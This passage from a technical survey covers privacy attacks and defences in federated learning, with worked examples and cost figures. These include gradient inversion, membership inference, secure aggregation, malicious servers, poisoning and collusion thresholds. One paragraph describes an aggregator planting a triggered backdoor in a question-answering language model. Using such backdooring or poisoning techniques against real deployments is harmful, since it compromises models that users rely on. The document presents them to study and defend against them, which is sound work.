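| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
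| Phone motion-sensor records (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The network had only two layers, and each participant took a single training step. The paper's abstract describes an "honestly trained network", but the tests used random starting weights, as in the first round of training. The attack recovered unusual records first. In one batch of 256 images, it recovered 61, mostly atypical ones, before it ran out of neurons with a single record. If the same holds for medical data, patients with rare conditions are more exposed than average patients.

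*SPEAR++* (2025) uses different algebra on the same type of layer. It handles batches ten times as large as its predecessor could and reportedly still works when participants add noise or take several local steps. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi put its limit at about 65 records for a layer of 1,000 neurons.

### Guessing the data behind a deeper network

Most image models do not start with a fully connected layer, so the division fails. An attacker can instead start with a random image, compute the update it would have produced, compare this with the real update and adjust the pixels to bring the two closer together. It repeats this thousands of times. Formally, it looks for the image *x* that minimises

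*D*(∇*L*(*x*, *y*), ∇*L*(*x*\*, *y*\*)) + λ*R*(*x*),

where *x*\* and *y*\* are the real image and label, *y* is the attacker's label, ∇*L* is the gradient and *D* measures the distance between two gradients. *R* penalises implausible images, such as those with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Attackers can often work out the label beforehand.

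Some attacks also use an image generator to restrict the search to realistic pictures. Their results look much better but may reveal little about the participant. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the real gradient with random noise in one such attack. The attack still produced convincing images of the right kind of object, because nearly everything in them came from the generator and the label.

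An attacker can search for text in a similar way, by adjusting the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model and then picking the nearest real words. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) includes language models among the targets of recent attacks. Du, Hu and colleagues, in *SoK* (a study of gradient leakage, not the survey of data minimisation with the same short title), consider the threat to language models limited so far. Most tests used models that classify text, whereas practical systems mainly train models that generate it word by word. A single wrong word can also change the meaning of a reconstructed sentence, so a text that looks almost right may disclose little.

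Language models can leak words more directly. Many store a table with one row of numbers for each word in their vocabulary, and a training step may change only the rows for words that occurred in the text. Anyone who can read the update then learns which words a person used, but not their order.

### Reconstruction under realistic conditions

Real participants usually take many training steps before they send an update. The weights change after each step, so the update sums gradients from slightly different models, and the attacker sees only the total. *SoK* measured the effect on eight small photographs, using a visual difference score where 0 is a perfect copy and anything above 0.1 counts as unrecognisable. The score rose from 0.005 after one step to 0.040 after two, 0.117 after four and 0.227 after eight.

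Larger batches and higher-resolution images also made reconstruction harder. The attacks worked well on images smaller than 64 by 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, but even when they recovered the outline of a clock, they missed the time it showed. They also worked mainly in early rounds. For VGG-11, an older image network, reconstruction failed after about 15 of 100 rounds. Guo and colleagues attribute this to trained models producing similar gradients for different images, which makes it hard to tell which image a gradient came from.

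The server probably knows a phone's batch size and learning rate, because it sends the phone the training program, although *SoK* argues that servers typically do not know these settings. Guo and colleagues tested how much knowing them helps an attacker. When participants went through their data five times in batches of 16, an attacker without the settings got a difference score of 0.328. An attacker that knew the settings and could imitate the training got 0.114, close to the limit of recognisability. Operators should therefore not rely on keeping these settings secret, although even the better-informed attacker did poorly.

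Valadi and colleagues gave their attacker still more help by having the participant train for one step on a single image whose label the attacker knew. Of five modern image classifiers, only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced the reconstruction almost to noise. Three models that locate objects in pictures resisted the attack under normal training. An older network, ResNet-18, leaked recognisable content or none, depending on whether normalisation came before or after each convolution.

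The study used only one target image per setting and excluded image generators. Valadi and colleagues warn that common medical imaging models are small and work at low resolution, like the models they found vulnerable.

Taking more local steps does not protect against every attack. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) examined image models adapted with LoRA, where each participant held 16 images and took two to eight steps per round. One attack, which added information about the position of image patches, worked better as the number of steps rose. Guo and colleagues had already recovered small images from LoRA updates, but failed with high-resolution ones. LoRA updates therefore do not reliably hide the data, even though they are much shorter.

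The attacks that recover training data and the attacks that fail mostly target different models. Exact recovery needs a fully connected first layer, while the failed attacks were on deep image networks. Tables of patient data often go into fully connected networks, so the Swedish authority was concerned about a kind of model that Valadi and colleagues did not test. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did recover tabular records, but only from updates made after a single local training step, and they leave several steps to future work.

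A server that departs from the protocol can recover far more of the training data. Guo and colleagues added a layer to the model sent to participants that separates the records in a batch, and recovered between 60 and 64 of 64 images at every batch size they tried, up to 64. Such a layer is easy to spot. *ARES* (2026) scales to large batches without changing the model's structure, so a participant that checks only the structure would miss it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check of the model's parameters before training begins, and concludes that with suitable detection these attacks pose no serious threat. On a phone, though, the company that runs the server usually also supplies the software that would perform the check.

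### Membership and labels

An attacker can learn something sensitive without reconstructing a record. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether a participant trained on it. If the participant is a clinic for a particular disease, confirming this effectively reveals the person's diagnosis. The attacker can compute the gradient for that record and check whether the update points in a similar direction, or test whether the trained model fits the record unusually well. Both methods require much less information than reconstructing an image, because the attacker only has to decide between yes and no.

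Label inference reveals which categories a participant's data contains, and often how many records belong to each. In a common kind of classifier, the final layer has one bias for each category, and its gradient is

average predicted probability − share of records with that label.

Suppose an untrained model gives each of ten diagnoses a probability of 10%. If the gradient for one diagnosis is −0.15, then 25% of the records in the batch have it, since 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. After several local steps, the attacker has to estimate the average prediction, so the result is less exact. *SoK* notes that labels can be sensitive in themselves, for example when they record what a customer bought.

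### Leaks from a correctly protected sum

Even with secure aggregation, the server receives the sum of the updates. If every participant takes one step on a batch of the same size, the sum is proportional to the gradient of one large batch containing everyone's records. The results for large batches therefore give a rough idea of what the server could recover.

If ten hospitals each train the simple network from the first experiment on 32 photographs, a server that can read each update could probably recover nearly all 320 images, because the attack recovered almost every image even from batches of 64. A server that can read only the sum of the updates would recover about 30 images, since the attack found 11.9% of the images in a batch of 300 and 9% in a batch of 350. It would not know which hospital an image came from. With 1,024 images in the sum, the share recovered falls to 0.7%.

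The label formula also works on the sum, but there it reveals how common each label is in the whole group. Membership inference may still show that a record was in the training data, but not which participant held it. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi cite 2024 work by Ngo and colleagues that found secure aggregation alone does not prevent membership inference.

A sum also fails to hide an entry that only one participant contributes to. If clinics A and B send 0 for some weight and C sends 4, the sum is 4, which is C's value. This can happen by chance when participants save traffic by setting small changes to zero, or when only one phone has typed a rare word. A malicious server can also cause it by altering the model so that everyone except its target sends zeros in certain positions. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi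 and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such attacks, including one that singles out text near chosen keywords to recover details like credit card numbers.

Their own protocol reveals an entry of the sum only if at least *t* participants contributed a non-zero value. It builds on Flamingo, a masking protocol in which a small group of users, called decryptors, helps the server remove the masks. A round works as follows:

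1. Each participant adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries, which the decryptors can also compute. It tells the server which entries these are.
2. The server passes the lists of entries to the decryptors, who count the contributors to each entry.
3. The decryptors return the extra masks only for entries with enough contributors. All other entries stay hidden.

If the server adds false contributors to reach the threshold, the decryptors return masks that do not match those in the sum, and the server still cannot read the entry. Participants who collude with the server could claim contributions they did not make, so the decryptors raise the threshold by the number of colluders they want to withstand. To guarantee five honest contributors despite ten colluders, they would set the threshold at fifteen.

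Suimon and colleagues measured the overhead in a simulation with 256 participants, 40 decryptors and updates of five million numbers, and assumed that 95% of those numbers were zero. They protected only the layers that attacks usually target, about 10% of the update. A user's traffic was 1.21 times as high as with Flamingo, and the server's was 1.07 times as high. Computation took 1.6 seconds longer for a user and 6 seconds longer for the server. Protecting 40% of the update, which may be necessary against a server that inserts extra layers, multiplied a user's computing time by up to 6.4.

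The threshold can also slow learning, because the server cannot update weights that too few participants changed. In a test on handwritten digits with 100 participants, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point when everyone held similar data. When each participant had only two of the ten digits, accuracy fell by up to five points at thresholds of 20 and 30, because participants with different data change different weights.

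The protocol also shows the server and the decryptors which entries each participant changed. If the protected entries stood for words, this list alone would reveal a person's vocabulary. Suimon and colleagues acknowledge that the list may allow inferences about a participant's data and leave that problem to future work.

### Which harm MPC prevents

Although MPC does not prevent leaks from the sum of the updates, it prevents access to anything more detailed. Lowering one of its settings can expose individual updates, each linked to a named participant and combining only that participant's records. The added harm is greatest for organisations with small batches and fully connected models, and probably modest for a phone that takes many training steps on a well-trained image model.

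The protection also assumes that the other participants are real. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) describes how a fully malicious server could fake all but one of the participants in a round. The server could then subtract the fake updates from the sum to recover the real person's update. Stronger protection against parties that break the rules can address this.

No MPC setting protects people against what the finished model has memorised. Gilbert points to research by Carlini and colleagues in which language models output confidential text from their training data. Someone with access only to the model can extract such text without seeing any update or sum.

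Differential privacy limits this kind of harm, including membership inference. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on a person's data, the result can raise that estimate to at most 73% with ε = 1 (again leaving δ aside). At the upper end of Gboard's ε range, the limit is 99.9999%, so the guarantee offers little protection, although real attacks may fall far short of that limit.

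## Protection against parties that break the rules

Semi-honest protocols hide an update only from parties that follow the protocol. An intruder who takes control of a server can read what arrives, falsify results, give participants conflicting accounts of who took part, or send them doctored models. Participants can also submit false updates. Malicious security stops some of these attacks, but others require separate checks. The extra work takes from less than 1% of a training round to more than an hour, depending on the protocol.

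### Tags that expose a changed share

Authentication tags would expose clinic B in the toy sum if it announced 14 instead of 13, raising the total from 24 to 25. The clinics hold shares of a secret key that none of them knows. They also hold shares of each number's tag, which is the number multiplied by the key. They now drop multiples of 101 instead of 100 because the check works best with a prime number.

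If the key is 37, the tag of the correct total is 37 · 24 = 888, which leaves a remainder of 80. After the clinics announce a total, each multiplies its key share by that total and subtracts its tag share. If the total is correct, the three results add up to zero.

| | Key share | Tag share | Result if the total is 24 | Result if the total is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | 71 | 83 |
| B | 90 | 70 | 70 | 59 |
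| C | 36 | 96 | 61 | 97 |
| Sum | 138 → 37 | 181 → 80 | 202 → 0 | 239 → 37 |

To hide the false total, B would have to lower its result by 37, the key. B does not know the key, so a guess has a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding. Real protocols use much larger numbers, which can reduce the chance to one in a trillion or less. The clinics also have to commit to their results before anyone reveals one. Otherwise, the last to reveal could choose a result that makes the sum zero.

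Clinics can add tags as easily as they add shares. Creating a tag is harder because it requires multiplying a hidden number by a hidden key, which uses up a multiplication triple.

If at most one of three servers cheats, copies of the shares can replace tags. In replicated secret sharing, each server holds two of the three shares. For clinic A's number, the servers would hold 61 and 20, 20 and 26, and 26 and 61. Each share is on two servers, so if one server changes a share, it no longer matches the honest server's copy. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) uses this redundancy to check the final sum. Each server computes the new model and then a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the model changes. The servers compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals the cheating. The drawback is that any two servers together hold all three shares.

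In many of these protocols, honest parties that detect cheating stop the computation instead of repairing the damage. Cryptographers call this security with abort. A cheating server can therefore still block the training.

### Traffic signs on three servers

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (Yuca, Internò et al., 2026) compares how long the same averaging task takes with semi-honest and malicious protocols. Its system, PPFLex, lets cars jointly train a model that recognises traffic signs. Ordinary averaging works poorly here because cars in different regions see different signs, so PPFLex builds on an earlier method, FedLEx. Each car first trains briefly on its own images and records the square of how far each weight moved. The average of these "guidance" lists later determines how strongly each weight may change. With very uneven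 data, the method raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points on German signs and 28.8 on Belgian ones.

The guidance lists also leak information about which signs a car has seen. Signs that warn of animals or schools, for example, hint at where someone drives. Yuca and colleagues simulated 120 cars, each with 300 images of one to four types of sign, and trained a classifier to guess a car's most frequent sign from its list. The classifier was right 50 to 84% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing, and was most accurate when a car had seen few types of sign.

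Yuca and colleagues attribute this attack to a malicious server, but the server only has to read the lists it receives, so semi-honest protection would stop it. The result supports using MPC but does not by itself justify the extra work of the maliciously secure version.

PPFLex replaces the single server with three, which a car maker, a mobility provider and an independent company might run. Each car sends them shares of its guidance list and later of its updates, so no single server can read either. If only two cars take part in a round, as in the timing tests, each can still work out the other's list from the average.

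The tests used a model with 1.68 million parameters and three small cloud computers on a fast local network. The table gives the average overhead of one secure computation over two cars' lists or updates.

| Protocol | Assumed servers | Who creates the shares | Preprocessing traffic | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated2k | Semi-honest, honest majority | Cars | Almost none | 20.5 s |
| Semi2k | Semi-honest, dishonest majority | Cars | Almost none | 25.5 s |
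| Replicated2k | Semi-honest, honest majority | Servers | 54 MB | 1,148.8 s |
| Semi2k | Semi-honest, dishonest majority | Servers | 31 GB | 1,369.5 s |
| PSReplicated2k | Malicious, honest majority | Servers | 266 MB | 1,521.5 s |
| SPDZ2k | Malicious, dishonest majority | Servers | 285.8 GB | 6,233.8 s |

The slowest configuration took 304 times as long as the fastest, but most of this gap comes from how the cars input their updates. In the two fastest configurations, each car splits its own update into shares, as the clinics did. Yuca and colleagues wrote this input method only for the semi-honest protocols. In the other four configurations, the servers jointly generate a random number *r* for every entry and reveal it to the car. The car returns the entry plus *r*, and the servers subtract *r*. Using this second method instead of the first made the semi-honest protocols more than fifty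 times slower.

Among the four configurations that take the detour, malicious security took 1.3 times as long as semi-honest security under an honest majority and 4.6 times as long under a dishonest majority. The dishonest-majority protocol, SPDZ2k, must prepare tags, and its preprocessing sends about 85 KB for each 8-byte number in the two cars' data. Yuca and colleagues suggest doing this work while the cars are idle. This would only partly help, because SPDZ2k still took 3,067 seconds after preprocessing, compared with 841 for its semi-honest counterpart.

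The detour is hard to avoid under a dishonest majority, because a car cannot compute a tag with a key that nobody knows. With an honest majority, a faster method seems possible. A car could send each share to the two servers that need it, and the servers could compare fingerprints of their copies. If this works, the 74-fold gap between 20.5 and 1,521.5 seconds is mostly due to missing software. An operator choosing between the existing programs still faces the whole gap, which grows in absolute terms as more cars take part. With ten cars, the fast semi-honest method took 76 seconds and PSReplicated2k took 5,804, so each additional car added about 7 seconds to the first and 9 minutes to the second.

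For a plain average, malicious security mainly ensures a correct result. A server that breaks the rules still receives only its own shares, so it can corrupt the sum but not read an update. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* notes that a cheating server can only add an error at this stage. Such an error may still harm privacy in the next round, because participants will train on the falsified model.

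### Signatures on who took part

A server in a masking protocol can also cheat by lying about who has dropped out, because it decides which participants count as dropouts and relays all messages between them. To read hospital X's update, it tells some of X's partners that X has dropped out, and they send their shares of X's mask key. It tells other partners that X has finished, and they send their shares of the seed for X's own mask. With enough shares of both secrets, the server can remove every mask from X's upload.

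*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* adds checks against this to a protocol in which each participant exchanges masks with only a few partners:

1. The server publishes one fingerprint for the complete list of public keys. Participants check that the keys they receive belong to that list, so the server cannot show different keys to different participants.
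2. Each participant signs a statement to its partners that its update is included, and the server forwards these statements.
3. The partners verify the signatures and sign an acknowledgment. They stop if the server lists anyone as both finished and dropped out.
4. A participant releases its shares only after it has received enough acknowledgments.

In the smallest test, with ten participants, each participant had five partners, and three shares were enough to recover a secret. A cheating server would need six shares, three for each of the two secrets. Five honest partners who release one share each supply only five, but if one of the five works for the server and releases both of its shares, the total reaches six. This attack depends on conflicting accounts, which the signed statements are meant to prevent.

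The model had 60,034 parameters and trained for 100 rounds. Compared with the semi-honest variant, the malicious one added the following:

| Participants | Extra protocol traffic | Extra aggregation time per round | Increase in total round time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8% | 0.17 s | 0.3% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 0.23 s | 0.7% |
| 70 | 13.1% | 0.26 s | 0.8% |

These checks add so little because their number depends on how many partners a participant has, not on the size of the model. PPFLex's maliciously secure protocols must authenticate millions of numbers, while these participants sign a few short statements. The percentage increases would probably be even smaller with a larger model. Going from no protection to semi-honest protection had a much larger effect, lengthening rounds by more than half, although cryptographic computation explains very little of that increase.

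The experiment measured overhead without attacks or deliberate dropouts, and the 70-participant result comes from a single run. The variant designed to protect against malicious parties does not guarantee that the server reports the right sum. Adding a notary, a separate party that helps participants verify the sum, roughly doubled the traffic.

The overhead of malicious security is different again when the parties compute more than a sum. *NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) presents a system that also hides the model from the participants, so even the training has to run on secret shares. The system divides users into small committees, and each committee computes on the shares of its members' data. For one training step on handwritten digits, a user's device computes for less than 350 milliseconds with semi-honest security and less than 700 with malicious security. Both versions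 assume an honest majority, and the main experiments assume that everyone selected for a step stays online.

### Different models for different participants

A server can get around secure aggregation without breaking any of the protocol's rules, just by sending different models to different participants, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. Secure aggregation protects the updates participants submit, but the server influences those updates through the models it gives them to train.

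The simpler attack makes every update except one zero. The hospital's neuron adds a bias to its weighted inputs, and its gradients are zero when the result is negative. If the server sends a bias of −10,000 along with weights of ordinary size, the result is negative for every plausible patient. The server can suppress a participant's gradients by switching off a whole layer this way.

If the server sends such a model to 999 phones and the real model to one, the masks cancel as intended and the server receives the correct sum of 999 zeros and one genuine update. The attack takes one round per victim, and adding more participants does not weaken it. It works even if secure aggregation is perfect, so malicious security within the aggregation protocol cannot stop it.

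The 999 phones could detect that their gradients are zero, so Pasquini and colleagues designed a second attack that affects only two parameters, about 0.0007% of the network. The server alters the victim's model so that these two parameters receive a non-zero gradient only if a particular image is in the batch. In everyone else's model, it makes their gradient zero. A non-zero entry in the sum then shows that the victim trained on that image, a link between record and participant that secure aggregation normally removes. In tests with small photographs, the attack correctly identified whether the image was in the batch about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% of the time in the worst setting. The errors were false positives caused by similar images.

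*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the attack requires only slight changes on the server. It also recommends the obvious remedy, which is to check that everyone received the same model. Researchers have proposed several ways to do so:

- **Signed fingerprints.** Each participant signs a hash of its model and sends it to the others through the server. They stop if the hashes differ. This adds an exchange of messages, which participants can often combine with the exchange of keys.
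- **Masks that depend on the model.** Pasquini and colleagues propose that each pair derive its mask from the shared secret and the model together. If A and B have the same model, A adds 40 and B subtracts 40. If B has a different model, it might subtract 71 instead, and the sum becomes meaningless. This adds no messages.
- **A vote.** Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, describe a protocol without pairwise masks, so they suggest that participants send their hashes to a small committee that helps to decrypt the sum. The committee excludes anyone whose hash differs from the majority's.

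A hash is a few dozen bytes long regardless of the model's size, so hash-based consistency checks are among the protections with the least overhead, and leaving them out saves almost nothing.

They do not help if the server sends the same manipulated model to everyone. Participants would then have to inspect the model itself. *Hear No Evil* gives a practical reason to do this before training, since a participant that spots a manipulated model can also skip the computation.

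Differential privacy offers limited protection against parties that break the rules. If the server is supposed to add the noise, it can simply leave it out. Noise that participants add themselves still works in principle, but each participant usually adds only a small share of the noise needed to protect a sum of many updates. If all the other updates are zero and their senders collude with the server and omit their noise, the victim is protected only by its own share. *Hear No Evil* also cites SEER, an attack that uses a manipulated model to get past commonly used forms of differential privacy.

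### Participants who do not exist

Comparing fingerprints works only if the other participants are real. A server that has filled a round with fake participants can sign on their behalf and confirm that everyone has the same model.

Secure aggregation protocols usually rely on a public-key infrastructure, a trusted directory that links each key to its owner. Gilbert objects that people who do not trust the server have little reason to trust this directory, because the server's operator could bribe, hack or impersonate whoever runs it. The checks in the EEG protocol do not resolve this, because they depend on an honest registration phase. They ensure that everyone sees the same list of keys but do not verify who owns them.

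Fake participants are a much greater danger in federated learning across phones than across institutions. Ten hospitals that sign a contract can exchange keys directly and would notice an eleventh. The owner of one phone among 1,000 doesn't know any of the other participants and cannot tell whether they exist.

Gilbert's alternative does not require the other participants to be honest. Each participant adds noise to its own update, which remains there even if the server isolates that update. Participants add more noise when a round has more participants, because noise averages out in a large group. Gilbert found that enough noise defeated the reconstruction attacks known in 2022. However, participants still rely on the server for the group's size, and a server that understates it would receive updates with less noise.

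A server can also tamper with the finished model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines an aggregator that plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, in a language model that answers questions. The server makes the change once, just before deployment, and sends the same model to everyone, so comparing fingerprints would not reveal it. The paper tests a simple defence in which participants compare the size of the latest change to the model with the sizes of earlier changes. This can catch large alterations but is of limited use against an attacker who keeps the change within the usual range.

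### Poisoned updates inside the sum

Secure aggregation hides the updates of dishonest participants as well as honest ones. Suppose 999 phones send updates that would raise a weight by 0.01 on average, and one phone sends −20. The sum is 9.99 − 20 = −10.01, so the average is about −0.01 and the weight moves the wrong way. A server that could read each update would spot the −20. With secure aggregation, it learns only the sum and cannot tell which phone is responsible.

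Attackers can use this technique, called boosting, to ruin a model or plant a backdoor. *Secure Aggregation Against Malicious Users* criticises earlier protocols for trusting users to submit correct inputs and warns that a false input can poison a model undetected. A participant can also upload random numbers instead of a correctly masked update, which makes the whole sum useless.

Malicious security does not prevent false inputs. PPFLex assumes honest cars even in its malicious configurations, and the EEG protocol is not claimed to stop poisoning. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states more generally that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality, and describes zero-knowledge proofs as the usual complement.

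A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the participant first publishes a commitment to its update, which hides the update and prevents the participant from changing it later. The participant then proves that the committed update stays within agreed limits and is the same one it masked. The limits usually apply to the update's largest entry and to its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

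If every entry must lie between −0.05 and 0.05, a lone attacker among the thousand phones can send nothing lower than −0.05. The overall average is then 0.00994, close to the honest phones' average of 0.01. A hundred attackers could still lower the overall average to 0.004, and two hundred could make it negative.

Ma and colleagues cite experiments in which limits of this kind mitigated many severe attacks. In one analysis of backdoors, a limit that 90% of honest updates would satisfy almost eliminated the effect of boosting. Ma and colleagues recommend such limits as a first line of defence, though more sophisticated attacks can evade them.

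### What checking an input costs

These proofs take far longer than the protection of the update itself. Ma and colleagues measured how long a participant's computation took on a single processor thread of a recent Apple computer:

| Task | Update of about 1,000 numbers | Update of about 16,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the update, sharing the key and making commitments | 0.05 s | 0.22 s |
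| Proving that the update stays within the limits | 0.52 s | 7.9 s |
| Proving that the encryption and key shares are correct | 0.49 s | 7.0 s |
| Total | 1.1 s | 15 s |

The time a participant needs per round grows almost in proportion to the length of the update. If this continued, a million parameters would take about 15 minutes, and PPFLex's traffic-sign model about 26 minutes. Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo for small models and consider large language models out of scope. The upload also grows, from 32 KB for 16,000 plain 16-bit integers to 660 KB.

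The server does less work because it can verify many proofs together. Each additional participant adds 3 to 15 milliseconds, so a thousand participants with the longer updates take about 15 seconds.

Systems also differ in what happens after a check fails. In RoFL and ACORN-detect, two earlier systems, the server has to abandon the round, so one persistent cheater can stop all training. Armadillo removes the cheater's update and finishes the sum. ACORN-robust does this too, but it finds cheaters through a series of exchanges and needs 9 to 13, compared with 3 for Armadillo. In simulations with a thousand participants, a round took 37 to 55 seconds with Armadillo and at least 203 to 341 seconds with ACORN-robust. Nearly all of the difference came from waiting for slow participants. Ma and colleagues estimated ACORN-robust's computing times because no implementation existed.

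Two servers can check inputs more efficiently if they do not collude. *ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, presents such a protocol, designed to withstand cheating by both participants and servers. The survey *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) reports that ELSA remains efficient when bandwidth is scarce, whereas the earlier systems RoFL and EIFFeL do not. Ma and colleagues object that companies rarely run servers that are truly isolated from each other, and that hiring an outside operator adds engineering work and its own risks.

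Input checks also make it harder to prove that a protocol withstands a cheating server. Many security proofs for secure aggregation consider an attacker who decides late in the round which participants count as dropouts. Such a proof must replace some masks afterwards and show that the attacker would see no difference. This is impossible if participants have already committed to their masks to prove that their inputs are valid. Ma and colleagues conclude that RoFL and ACORN-detect lack a formal proof of their claimed privacy against a malicious server, though they do not rule out that someone could find one. Their own protocol withstands cheating participants, but its privacy guarantee assumes that the server follows the rules. An operator who adds these input checks may therefore have to accept a weaker guarantee against a cheating server.

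### Filters that compare updates

Limits on single updates cannot stop attackers who imitate honest participants. In the Min-Max attack, the attackers choose an update that is no further from any honest update than the honest updates are from one another. This update passes every limit that honest updates pass, but all the attackers push in the same harmful direction. *ScionFL* (2022) tested the attack on ELSA with a small image model and 10% of participants corrupt, and concluded that ELSA's limits do not protect sufficiently.

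Stronger defences compare the updates with one another. The server can take the median of each entry instead of the average, or discard updates that point in an unusual direction. This is easy when the server can read the updates, but takes a lot of computation when they are hidden, because it replaces additions with large numbers of comparisons. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) explain in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* that each comparison of hidden numbers must also go through every digit. A program normally stops at the first difference, but here stopping early would reveal something about the numbers.

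Their own system avoids this problem by letting the server read every update. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches that of the sum of all updates, discards updates whose similarity is below a threshold and averages the rest. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it applied the filter correctly, which outsiders can check without seeing any update or learning how many were rejected. Accuracy under several poisoning attacks fell by less than 4% on average, and the proofs took minutes to create and verify at the scale tested.

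## How many parties must collude to break the protection

Tags, signatures and proofs catch parties that break the rules, but they do not stop parties from secretly sharing what they know. In a masking protocol, the server uses shares held by participants to finish a round after some of them drop out, and colluding participants can use the same shares to help it unmask a single update. The collusion threshold here is the largest number of participants who can pool their knowledge with the server and still learn only what the sum reveals about anyone else's update.

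The collusion threshold is different from the dropout tolerance and the number of participants in the sum. Suppose ten hospitals split their secrets so that any six can restore them. The collusion threshold is five, because five hospitals have one share too few to restore a secret, even with the server's help. The dropout tolerance is four, because the remaining six can still remove the masks. The number of participants in the sum is the number of hospitals that uploaded in time, and it determines how well the total hides each update. If all ten upload and five collude, the five can subtract their own updates from the total and learn the sum of the other five, even if the collusion threshold is higher.

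### Dropouts and colluders draw on the same shares

If the hospitals require only four shares instead of six, the round survives six dropouts instead of four, but four hospitals can now expose a fifth. Whatever number they choose,

collusion threshold + dropout tolerance = number of participants − 1.

*Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) proves that no protocol of this type can exceed this limit. Suppose any five of the ten hospitals could remove the masks without the others. Five colluding hospitals could then help the server compute the sum of all ten updates, and secretly repeat the last step as if hospital X had dropped out, which would give the sum of the other nine. The difference between the two sums is X's update. Finishing a round must therefore take at least one more hospital than the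 number that may collude.

The same paper measures how much traffic a higher threshold requires. Its scheme uses random masks as long as the update, so its security does not depend on an attacker's computing power. To remove the masks, each remaining participant sends

1 / (*N* − *T* − *S*)

of an update, where *N* is the number of participants, *T* the collusion threshold and *S* the number who drop out during this step. With five participants, a threshold of two and an update of six numbers, each sends two numbers if everyone stays, three if one leaves and six if two leave. In nearly all cases, no scheme can send less.

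For ten hospitals with 4 MB updates and no dropouts, lowering the threshold from eight to five would cut this last message from 2 MB to 0.8 MB. But whatever the threshold, each hospital also uploads its 4 MB masked update and sends the others 36 MB of key material beforehand, so the lower threshold would save about 3% of its traffic.

The limit also applies when participants reach the server through relays, such as one per region. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that secure aggregation is possible only if the number of surviving users exceeds the collusion threshold. If at least three relays survive with at least four users each, the system can withstand at most eleven colluders.

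Designers can tolerate more dropouts without lowering the threshold if they add parties. In NOMAI, where small committees train the model on secret shares, Sun and colleagues add one committee member for every dropout they want to survive. They must then recheck the threshold, because a larger committee may contain more corrupt members.

### Sharing secrets with a few neighbours

Much larger savings come from changing who holds the shares. In the original protocol, everyone exchanges masks and shares with everyone else, so the work grows with the square of the group's size. *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) describes a protocol, known as SecAgg+, in which each participant exchanges them with only a few random "neighbours". The masks still cancel within each pair. In a round with 10,000 participants, of whom 5% are corrupt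 and 5% drop out, each participant needs to contact only 3% of the others. For a model with a million parameters, a phone would generate about 1.2 GB of masks instead of 40 GB.

A colluder now holds shares only of its own neighbours' secrets, so the attacker needs colluders in the right places. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants collude with the server. Each participant shares its secrets with 10 random neighbours, any 6 of whom can restore them. If each neighbour is corrupt with a probability of 1/5, the chance that at least six are corrupt is

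Σ C(10, *i*) · 0.2^*i* · 0.8^(10−*i*) for *i* = 6 to 10, or about 0.6%.

On average, the server can therefore read the updates of about five of the 800 honest participants in each round, or roughly 2,500 updates over 500 rounds.

With 40 neighbours and a threshold of 24, the attacker still needs 60% of a participant's neighbours, but the chance of controlling that many falls to about one in 28 million. The share of corrupt neighbours varies less in a larger sample, so it rarely reaches 60% when the average is 20%. The server would have to wait about 35,000 rounds to read one update.

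The next table adds the time to generate masks for a million parameters at the speed of the 2017 prototype. The server's time assumes that 100 participants drop out.

| Neighbours | Shares needed | Honest participants exposed per round | Time per participant | Time for the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.2 s | 0.5 min |
| 40 | 24 | 0.00003 | 0.7 s | 1.4 min |
| 70 | 42 | Less than one in a billion | 1.3 s | 2.2 min |
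| All 999 | 600 | None | 18 s | 27 min |

Reducing the number of neighbours from 999 to 70 provides nearly all of the saving and adds almost no risk, as long as the assumption about corrupt participants holds. Reducing it further to 10 saves each participant about one more second but exposes five people per round.

Ten neighbours would also be unreliable. If 10% of participants drop out, the chance that a participant loses five or more of its ten neighbours is 0.16%. The whole sum is unusable if even one secret cannot be restored, so about four rounds in five would fail. An operator could reduce failures to about 1% of rounds by requiring four shares instead of six, but the number of exposed participants would rise from 5 to about 97. Forty neighbours and a threshold of 24 would reduce failures to about one round in 11,000 without exposing more participants.

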